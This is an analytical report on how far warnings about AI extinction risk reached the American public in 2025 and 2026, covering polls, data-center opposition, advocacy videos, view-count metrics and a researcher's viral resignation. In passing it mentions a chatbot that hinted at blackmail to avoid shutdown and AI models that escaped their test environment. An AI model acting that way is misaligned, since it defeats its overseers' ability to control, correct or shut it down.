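Much more evidence links AI's rise as a voter concern to jobs, electricity bills and data centers than to fear of extinction. The surveys in Blue Rose Research's slides end in March 2026, so the rise they show came before the escaped models in July and the resignations and disclosures of September. Warnings from 2025, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's book, could have contributed, but the slides are almost entirely about work and the cost of living. In one March survey, 79 percent of respondents were concerned that the government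 had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 77 percent that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear.

Such figures should not be read too literally. Blue Rose Research found that 56 percent of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while 52 percent were concerned about a job loss in the next year with no cause given. The second concern includes the first, so it should be at least as common. Mentioning AI apparently makes people more worried about unemployment, much as it makes them more worried about extinction.

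Changes over time are a better guide. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that young adults' worries about AI, including over jobs, had kept growing. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern about AI's effects on the environment also grew over the year to September.

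Data centers became a local target for these worries. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) traced the opposition to electricity rates, water use and doubts about how many jobs the buildings would create. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 people, 52 percent of likely voters in the last week of October thought building new data centers was bad for the country, and 26 percent thought it was good. On election day, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centers along with other developments.

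Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centers run things like Netflix and GPS navigation, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met younger union members who feared that AI would end the careers they were just starting. These complaints are about money, work and who benefits, and people can have them without having heard that AI might kill everyone.

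Still, a ranking doesn't show voters' reasons, and extinction warnings may have had an indirect effect. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same webinar that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. He also thought broader fears about AI affected how voters saw data centers. Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk and opposition to data centers rose in the same months, and some voters surely connected the two. To find out how many, a pollster would have to ask people who rank AI highly to explain why in their own words.

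### Evidence from campaigners

Surveys suggest that voters side with campaigners who want candidates to talk about superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent opposed developing "superhuman" AI under current conditions, including 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it. The rest of the 64 percent would accept it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent wanted development to continue as normal or go as fast as possible.

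The institute campaigns against building such systems, so it matters how the firm asked the questions. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also said many AI researchers expected that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which most people had probably never thought about. The answers show how Americans react after a short briefing, which is useful to a campaigner planning one, but they are weak evidence of what Americans believed beforehand.

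After the briefing, 66 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Between 61 and 66 percent said the same of each of the other five risks on the list, including 65 percent for the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. People seem to have objected to the whole list about equally, so the extinction result is not strong evidence of particular support for the movement's central argument. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason not to build the technology. That share seems implausibly high, and some respondents may have chosen "very bad" because they thought extinction would be very bad.

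Bryson Gillette also reported that concern rises with knowledge: 79 percent of the people who knew most about AI's current abilities called extinction a good reason not to build, against 48 percent of those who knew least. But the correct answers on the knowledge test included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. These are among the facts that AI safety advocates publicise most often, so people who had heard the warnings would tend to score higher. The correlation might mean that learning about AI makes people worry, or only that people who follow the warnings know their content.

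A year later Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64 percent in 2025 doesn't show that opposition fell, because the earlier survey covered all adults and its figure included people who would accept the technology once it was safe. Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could sway the midterms, but Cygnal's 1 percent makes that unlikely, since people can oppose something by a wide margin without voting on it.

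In spring 2026, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, described about five shifts of talking to people in the street about the danger from AI. The volunteer used direct phrases such as "could lose control over", and about nine in ten of the voters who stopped stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer said no other issue had gone so well in roughly 160 hours of canvassing since 2020.

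One canvasser's account can show very little. The volunteer already cared about AI risk, talked only to people willing to stop, and judged which conversations had been persuasive. Nobody checked later how these people voted or what they remembered, or tried a script about rent for comparison. Many of the voters were college graduates in a Democratic area. The account is better evidence that voters, at least in that district, no longer walk away from the topic than that they had already heard of extinction risk.

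The volunteer's phrase "losing control" is as ambiguous in conversation as in a poll. While advising campaigns, Mamo heard from voters who felt the world was spinning faster and was less and less in their control. A voter who nods when a canvasser says "we could lose control over it" may be thinking about layoffs. The volunteer admitted to not pushing people as far as saying they feared extinction more than unemployment.

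### Liberals and conservatives

Liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, and conservatives have not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

Other questions from 2026 show a similar tendency, though they compare parties or past votes instead of ideology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* covered the fear that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported a poll by Politico and the research firm Public First.

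| Question | Liberals, Democrats or Harris voters | Conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, September 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race, 2026 (YouGov) | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| AI risks are very serious, September 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | +24 |
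| Oppose a data center within 3 miles of home, July 2026 (Washington Examiner) | 53% | 33% | +20 |

The change of government is one possible explanation. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to worry less about dangers when they trust those in charge. Mousicos notes that the Trump administration has largely backed away from regulating AI, which would give liberals more reason to worry. But if the change of government were the only cause, conservatives should have become less worried, and their figure barely moved. The news of 2026 may have raised everyone's worry while the change of president lowered conservatives'. One reading from 2023 and one from 2026 are not enough to tell, and readings from just before and just after January 2025 would help a great deal.

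People may also be following the politicians and commentators they trust. Sanders has taken up the warning on the left, and a liberal who ignored Yudkowsky might listen to him. Bannon and Beck have taken it up on the right, but they do not seem to have raised conservatives' worry overall. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports a split among MAGA supporters, with 27 percent favouring a pause in developing advanced AI and nearly 55 percent wanting companies to keep going while Congress worked on regulations. Pew's finding that half of adults agreed with neither party on AI also suggests that many voters had not adopted a party line, at least in July.

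Distrust of technology companies is another possible explanation, and Persily thought it caused much of the anger at data centers. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research found that 88 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris thought the country was rigged for the elite, with big corporations playing by their own rules, compared with 41 percent of Trump voters. A warning that a few companies are risking everyone's lives would fit what most Harris voters already believed. But distrust of AI companies is not limited to liberals, since 74 percent of all adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Liberals were also no more worried than conservatives in 2023, so distrust can explain the change only if it has grown among liberals since then or if they have started applying an old distrust to AI.

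The shift may not be specific to AI. In Gallup's October survey, Democrats gave most issues more importance than Republicans did, as one might expect from the party out of power. Some liberals could be reporting a general sense that things are going badly. The group's membership may also have changed, because the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 2023.

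Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Its overall measure combined 16 different concerns, so it could easily miss a political split over extinction. A model that included both politics and demographic traits explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's concern. YouGov's figures also show overlap between political groups. Even in September 2026, more than four in ten conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, and nearly four in ten liberals did not say they were.

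Opposition to data centers is split more evenly between the parties at the ballot box than in some of these polls. Most self-identified Republicans in the CBS News exit polls did not want a new data center in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. Voters there were deciding about a particular building and its effect on their bills, and they could oppose it without taking a view on Trump, Sanders or existential risk from AI.

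## Audience figures for advocates' own channels, funded creators and paid placements

Polls suggest that more Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of extinction than in 2022, but they don't record where people got the idea. Campaign groups can count the views on their own channels and on the channels they pay. Those counts range from a few thousand, for one of the most active groups, to more than ten million.

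ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026. Over about the same period, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, one paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million views and the *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Together, these two videos had 3.4 million views, more than 400 times the total for ControlAI's own channel.

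ControlAI has far too few YouTube followers to account for the audience of the paid videos, so this part of its work reaches people beyond its own supporters. But the exact ratio of 425 means less than it seems to, because the 8,000 is so small. If one of ControlAI's own videos had picked up 100,000 views, the ratio would have been about 31, even though the paid videos would have been just as successful. The ratio also doesn't hold for advocacy groups in general. AI in Context, another advocacy group's own channel, has more than 10 million views on its first video alone.

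The 3.4 million may combine two different audiences. The 1.6 million views could well belong to ControlAI's film with Rational Animations, which already had 1.4 million in 2025. If so, nearly half the total came from a channel that regularly covers AI safety, where many viewers had probably heard the argument before. *SciShow* viewers come for general science. Counting only their views gives a ratio of 225 to 1, which better indicates how far ControlAI's spending reached beyond people who already followed the debate.

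ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, gives a much larger figure in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). Between December 2024 and January 2026, the group published 14 videos with creators whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total. That total is the creators' potential audience. It counts some people more than once, because people who subscribe to one science channel often subscribe to several, and most subscribers skip any given video.

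Miotti also reports that more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. The first figure is firmer than any view count because it counts people, each of whom had to do something. They sent about five messages each, so the message total exaggerates how many took part. The roughly 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video could account for little more than 1 percent of the messages. The 30,000 are fewer than one in 10,000 people in the two countries. Like protest turnout, that figure is far too low to measure how many people know about extinction risk, because people can know about it without acting.

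The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships and online ads after analysing their impact. Its *Half-year update* attributed slower newsletter growth and a fall in website visits mainly to the reduced marketing spending, so the marketing had evidently been bringing people in. But 80,000 Hours wants people who will change careers. ControlAI wants people to write to Congress, so it has much more to gain from a *SciShow* viewer who learns that some scientists fear extinction but stays in the same job.

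### Channels that specialise in AI risk

People in AI safety repeatedly mention four channels when they discuss YouTube: Rational Animations, Drew Spartz's Species, AI in Context, and the channel of Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety to camera for about ten years. AI in Context makes documentaries with a presenter, film lighting and sets. 80,000 Hours published its view counts in early 2026. Most of the cost figures come from Abramovitch and Chen, who asked the creators for them or estimated them.

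| Channel | Audience figure | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | Over 10 million views for the first video, over 3 million for the second | About $126,000 for the first video, including staff time |
| Species | Over 300,000 subscribers in spring 2026 | About $200,000 by September 2025, half of it the value of Spartz's own time |
| Rational Animations | 1.4 million views for the ControlAI film in 2025 | About $4.4 million in grants |
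| Robert Miles | About 46 million minutes watched on his own channel by September 2025 | About $300,000 in grants |

AI in Context started with no audience of its own. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* noted 178,000 views on the third day, which is very unusual for a new channel. Some of the first viewers were already close to the movement, because 80,000 Hours had announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. But even if every recipient had watched it once, they would make up only about 5 percent of 10 million views. The team also noticed that people became more likely to click on the video over time, as YouTube showed it to people other than newsletter readers.

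Most of the audience therefore came from outside the organisation's own following. But YouTube recommends videos to people who have watched similar ones, so some viewers who had never heard of 80,000 Hours may already have been watching videos about AI every week. At least some viewers were sceptics. Commenters on the first video called it fear-mongering, or objected that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. The second video was about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and some commenters complained that it was too hard on Musk, while others found it too soft. However, the first video had only about one comment for every 250 views, and people who comment are rarely typical viewers.

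The team has no good data on who watches or on whether the videos change what anyone does. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour spent reading its website. That hundredfold range shows how little one can learn from a view count. The team also saw little effect on views when Hank Green recommended the second video to his followers, though many new subscribers mentioned him.

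The channel's third video went through the whole argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One commenter praised it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested the script on one. This is a single opinion, but a channel that draws a mass audience with a story about a rogue chatbot can easily lose many of those viewers when it explains the theory behind the danger.

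Spartz's most successful video owed much to its title. It covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted at blackmail to prevent it. Spartz told a gathering of creators in Berkeley that the video flopped until he found a detail in Anthropic's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder". By his count, it went on to reach 10 million views. If that is right, the video reached well beyond his 300,000 subscribers, who would account for only 3 percent of the views if each watched once.

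Only the title changed, so public interest in AI cannot explain the difference between a flop and a hit. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the channel makes dozens of preview images for each video, most of them after the video is out. A better title or picture can therefore multiply a channel's views, so a jump in views from one year to the next is poor evidence that more people want to hear about extinction. Someone who clicked because of the word "murder" is less likely to have come for AI than someone who chose a long interview with a researcher, so such a title probably brings in more non-specialists, who may also leave sooner.

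Miles has the most specialised audience of the four. Many of his viewers found him through Computerphile, a computer science channel where he often appears, and several people who work on AI safety credit his videos with getting them into the field. Outside estimates of an audience can be too low. Abramovitch put the total for Miles's channel at 31.6 million minutes, but Miles's own records showed 46.4 million. Miles estimated that his Computerphile videos added about 97 million more. Like ControlAI, he reached more people on somebody else's channel than on his own, although Computerphile's viewers were already interested in computers.

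Data on viewers' age or nationality are rare for any of this material. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips of AI interviews on TikTok, reported that 61 percent of his viewers were over 35 and about a third were in the United States. That is older than TikTok's audience is usually assumed to be, and it suggests that short clips reach people who would never listen to a full podcast. Only about 15 percent of the 1.4 million views of his most popular clip lasted to the end.

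### Recruiting creators who already have an audience

Most advocates have few followers, so several programs now train people who already have an audience for other subjects. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took in about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks in early 2026, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. The fellowship required 60 percent of their posts during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society.

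One of the fellows, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT. She told the Inquirer that about 70 percent of her audience are women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora, and that they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. If her description is right, her followers are much closer to a non-specialist audience than Robert Miles's viewers are. But she mostly talks about AI and jobs. Videos about workplace automation counted towards the 60 percent requirement, as did videos about catastrophe, so a fellow could meet it without mentioning extinction.

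The same problem affects the 30 projects that the Future of Life Institute has funded. Videos that AI safety groups pay for are often about how fast the technology is improving, or about odd behaviour by existing systems, and some of the creators mostly post about other subjects. Adding up their views would greatly overstate how many people had heard that AI might kill everyone. Lists of famous names can overstate the audience too. Advocates have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, but the warning won't reach those subscribers through the channel unless the hosts make a video about it.

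The institute appears to have spent far more on advertising than on creators. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), puts the cost of the institute's ad campaign in key American states at $8 million, enough to cover its planned $100,000 a month for creators for more than six years. According to the article, a mother in the ads described her child's suicide to argue for regulating AI, so viewers heard a case against AI companies rather than a warning about extinction.

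Huxiu also describes a video of 5 September 2026 by Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular science channel. She said that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. The firm would not reveal who was paying. It had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened to look. Hossenfelder turned down the offer. She added that others pay creators to be optimistic about AI, and that most such deals stay secret. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, a group opposed to regulation, pays $5,000 for each upbeat post.

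This is a second-hand account of an offer from an unnamed firm, and nothing in it connects the offer to any of the groups above. If secret deals are as common as Hossenfelder believes, however, some of the audience attributed to independent channels may have come through paid placements, because a popular scientist who warns about extinction for an undisclosed fee is hard to distinguish from an independent one. The total audience would be the same, but some of it would wrongly appear to have been reached without campaigners' money.

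### A score designed for donors

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a unit that would let donors compare AI safety videos, much as health charities compare the years of healthy life that different treatments buy. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and the formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three factors give the minutes people spent watching, and the others are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, is higher for viewers with more influence or resources, and usually lies between 0.1 and 100. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average Robert Miles video. If a donor would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.5. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the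 donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5. A video calling for faster AI development might get −1.

The example below uses *Writing Doom*, a short film that Suzy Shepherd wrote and made on a small budget. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* lists the film as 27 minutes long, with 500,000 views. The audience weight of 4 is the one Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, and the weights for fidelity and alignment are assumptions.

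| Factor | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Length in minutes | 27 | 13.5 million |
| Share watched | 1/3 | 4.5 million |
| Audience quality | 4 | 18 million |
| Fidelity | 0.5 | 9 million |
| Alignment | 1 | 9 million |

The last step is to divide by the cost. Trazzi believes that Shepherd spent less than $20,000, which would mean each dollar bought at least 450 quality-adjusted minutes, compared with 150 to 300 for channels that Abramovitch and Chen consider good. However, they also count a creator's unpaid time as a cost. If Shepherd's time was worth another $20,000, the result would fall to 225.

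The audience weight can easily affect the score more than the number of viewers does. Suppose 1,000 officials and researchers with a weight of 100 watch ten minutes of a lecture, and 50,000 people with a weight of 1 watch ten minutes of a film. If the other weights are equal, the lecture scores 1 million and the film 500,000, although the film had fifty times as many viewers. Abramovitch's extreme example is an audience of only the President of the United States, with a weight of up to 1 billion. At that maximum, one minute of the President's time would equal ten minutes from each of 100 million people with a weight of 1.

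Abramovitch also calculated that a 30-second Super Bowl ad in 2025 would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, about a third of the country. He credited it with about 24 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, after tripling the figure because the viewers were mostly American. A good AI safety channel scores roughly six to twelve times as high per dollar. That ranking may well be right for a donor who wants to recruit researchers. But a donor who wanted the public to hear the warning would choose the ad, because no AI safety channel on YouTube could reach 120 million people in half a minute.

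Abramovitch introduced the audience weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. They all named Miles first, and Abramovitch eventually gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. But he had met most of the 50 at an event space and a regular gathering in San Francisco that attract people interested in AI safety, and he acknowledged that this had biased the answers. A channel that such people love gets a high weight partly because its viewers already care about the subject, which should lower its weight in a measure of public reach.

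Michael Dickens, who commented on the analysis, ranked the channels by views per dollar and got a completely different order. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, AI in Context had 36, Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5. Abramovitch had given the TikTok clips a combined quality weight of only 0.1. Dickens also suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters much less than the first, in which case total minutes would favour long videos for people who have already heard the argument. Abramovitch asked in reply when Dickens had ever acted on a video of a minute or less, and defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy for engagement. Views per dollar is also a flawed measure, because it counts a few seconds of a clip the same as an hour of a documentary.

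Trazzi also found errors in the underlying counts. Abramovitch and Chen had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three videos about killer drones and nuclear war, and Trazzi estimated that the podcast itself had roughly 1 million. He also suspected that some podcasts had bought views through advertising. He reckoned that a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes would have 20 to 40 times as many likes if its viewers had chosen to watch it.

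Trazzi's main objection was that watching a video is not the same as acting on it. He quoted an earlier comment by Abramovitch that donors are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. Prompted by the emails that Siliconversations generated from a fairly small audience, Trazzi proposed a new formula that multiplies views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. He added weights for originality and for work that others neglect. He also admitted that counting immediate action could be short-sighted, since a career change may take years. Another critic compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents.

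Trazzi's formula would help a campaign choose its next video, but it keeps the audience weight, so it doesn't measure public reach either. It also doesn't solve Martin Percy's problem of what viewers understood. That would require questioning them, because someone can watch a whole video, or even send an email from a template, without being able to explain why AI might be dangerous.

### A book and a film for paying customers

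The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the documentary *The AI Doc* reached people through shops and cinemas. Buying a book or a ticket takes more effort than starting a video, so a sale is a stronger sign of interest than a view, and buyers are more likely than viewers to have been interested already.

The book came out in September 2025 and reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The sales needed to reach a given rank vary with the competition that week. One reader on the forum was puzzled that the book had so few Amazon reviews. Before publication, supporters had put pre-orders at about 5,000 and discussed how many more would lift the book to first place. These orders probably came mostly from people who already knew of Yudkowsky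 and Soares. Even sales of 100,000, a great success for a book of this kind, would be about one copy for every 2,700 American adults.

Sales are a poor guide to how many people came across the book, though. Library readers can borrow *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without adding to sales, and according to its listing on the library app Libby, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it among their best books of 2025. Bookshops also tend to stock and display bestsellers. The title is practically the whole warning, so even people who only saw the book on a shop table had some exposure to the argument. Nobody knows how many people saw it that way, or how many of them realised it was about AI.

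*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its director, Daniel Roher, as he prepares to become a father and asks leading figures in AI about its dangers and promise. It took $1,271,825 in American cinemas, including $646,020 on the opening weekend, according to the film-revenue site The Numbers (*The AI Doc*, 2026). At an assumed average of $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it there, or somewhat fewer if some went twice.

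*The AI Doc* drew a small audience even for a documentary with a famous subject. Fortune (2026) reported that *Melania*, a film about the First Lady, opened with $7 million, the best opening weekend for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films. *The AI Doc* made about an eleventh of that. *Melania* is an unusual comparison because the president hosted a premiere with members of his cabinet. Its director had said that nobody can expect a documentary to do well in cinemas. Box-office figures also leave out the many people who watch documentaries later at home.

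The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026, about 55 for every cinema ticket sold. Film companies often pay YouTube to show trailers as ads before other videos, so some of those viewers may not have chosen to watch it. Their views would show little about enthusiasm for the film, but would be better evidence that its warning reached people who hadn't gone looking for it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, features prominently in the trailer. He has also appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders, whose following is much larger than any advocacy group's.

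## A warning that spread widely: Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

In September 2026, seven posts on X by Jacob Coxon drew far more views than anything a campaign group had made or paid for. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model takes in vast amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Just before 8 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 September, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about his resignation from Anthropic. According to The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site, Coxon posted on X within 20 minutes, from an account with almost no earlier activity.

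In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Many journalists quoted a line from the third post, which said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives often choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He addressed the last post to other researchers at AI companies, so he apparently wanted to reach insiders as well as the public.

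Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, backed Coxon within hours. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* quotes Hubinger's reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Early the next morning, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger had also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but he worried about a later system produced by AI that improves itself.

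Coxon's estimate changed as others repeated it. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave it as over 10 percent "this decade", which moves the date from about 2036 to about 2030. One congressman's post gave it as a flat 10 percent with no date.

Coxon was on national television by Wednesday, with interviews by Bret Baier on Fox News and Anderson Cooper on CNN. Time and Wired also interviewed him, and NBC News and Variety ran stories. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) noted that he was echoing earlier concerns from people inside and outside the industry. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. Somebody created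 a Wikipedia article about him that day. Gizmodo's writer was astonished at the size of the reaction to old news, and mentioned that it had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow.

Later that week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reported. He also published a plan to keep building. Viewers who wondered whether Coxon was exaggerating could therefore hear his former boss's answer.

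### The view counts

Other researchers had resigned from the same companies over safety and posted about it on the same platform. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's numbers with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic.

| Resignation | When counted | Views on X | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
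| Leike, May 2024 | September 2026 | 6.1 million | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | After 48 hours | About 1 million | Lichtenberg |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 9 September | Over 115 million | Axios |
| Coxon, September 2026 | About 10 September | Over 150 million | The Daily Wire |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 13 September | 169 million | paddo |

Coxon's count on 13 September was about 28 times Leike's. After one day, it was already more than 100 times Sharma's count after two days.

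Sharma is a poor comparison, however. NE Herald's *"World in peril"* describes his letter as reflective and poetic, with references to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, and he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", only one of them AI. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes, a complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", reads like part of a dispute about how to run a company. Neither man wrote anything as blunt as "kill us all", so comparing the counts means comparing different messages as well as different moments.

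X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile, even if the person doesn't click on it or stop scrolling to read it. Someone who sees the post on a laptop in the morning and on a phone at lunch adds two views. A post that stays near the top of people's feeds for days, while the people they follow argue about it, will probably appear to many of them repeatedly.

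X had 125 million daily mobile users worldwide in January 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*. Coxon's post drew 150 million views, or 1.2 for each of those users. The views could have come from 150 million different people, because the estimate leaves out people who use X only on a computer or open it less than once a day, and the views built up over about two days. But X would have had to show the post to more people than use its app on a normal day, and to none of them twice.

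Lichtenberg confused views with accounts when he wrote that "over 100 million accounts on X" were telling us that the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can safely hold, was open. A hundred million accounts would be 80 percent of X's daily mobile users, and the view count doesn't show how many accounts there were. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, an essay critical of Coxon, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) likewise treated the views as "a hundred million-plus people" who had read the post within a day. The view count also doesn't show what viewers thought, and some of the people who saw Coxon's posts mocked them.

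The number of people who saw Coxon's post on X is the number of views divided by the average number of times each person saw it. X hasn't published that average. If it was three, the post's 150 million views came from 50 million people. If it was five, they came from 30 million, and if it was ten, from 15 million. If 30 million people saw the post and a third of them were American, then about 10 million Americans saw it on X in its first two days, or roughly one US adult in 27.

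Even the lowest of these estimates, 15 million people, is very large compared with the audiences for the movement's other efforts. It is more than eight times the number of views, let alone viewers, of the *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored, and about 140 times the number of people who saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas. Most of the people who saw the post can't have been specialists, because Axios describes people who follow AI closely as a tiny part of X's users. If there were 2 million such people, each would have had to see the post 75 times to produce all 150 million views.

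It is less clear how many of them saw the word "kill". X counts views separately for each post in a series, and the totals that journalists quoted are presumably for the first, which ends by inviting people to read on. That post mentions superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" but doesn't say that AI could wipe out humanity. People who read only that post may have learned just that a man had quit his job because he thought two companies were reckless. The extinction claim came two posts later and probably had fewer views there, although screenshots and headlines brought it to many people who never opened the series.

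Television may have done more to inform the people who are hardest to reach. Someone watching Fox or CNN on a Wednesday evening didn't choose to hear about AI, and may not use X. Cable news viewers are older than the general public, and Annenberg's summer survey found that people 65 and over were less likely than young adults to have heard much about AI. An interview of several minutes also allows time to explain the argument, unlike a post seen in passing.

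### Why this warning spread further than earlier ones

More senior people had already given the same warning, and Coxon didn't claim to be revealing anything. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to say much the same. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth such exit or joint statement since 2023, and thinks the audience had changed more than the argument.

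His main evidence is the anger over data centers. Data centers were not yet a political issue when Hinton spoke, and they still faced hardly any organised opposition when Leike resigned a year later. Three sets of polls then showed American opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity rates.

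Anger about data centers could have given people a reason to share Coxon's warning, but it can't have given them much reason to believe it, since concerns about electricity bills have little to do with whether AI could end the human race. His first post accuses two AI companies of recklessness, and someone fighting one of those companies over a building site could repost it enthusiastically while having no opinion about superintelligence. If this happened, anger about data centers helps explain the number of views but explains much less about how many people accepted the warning.

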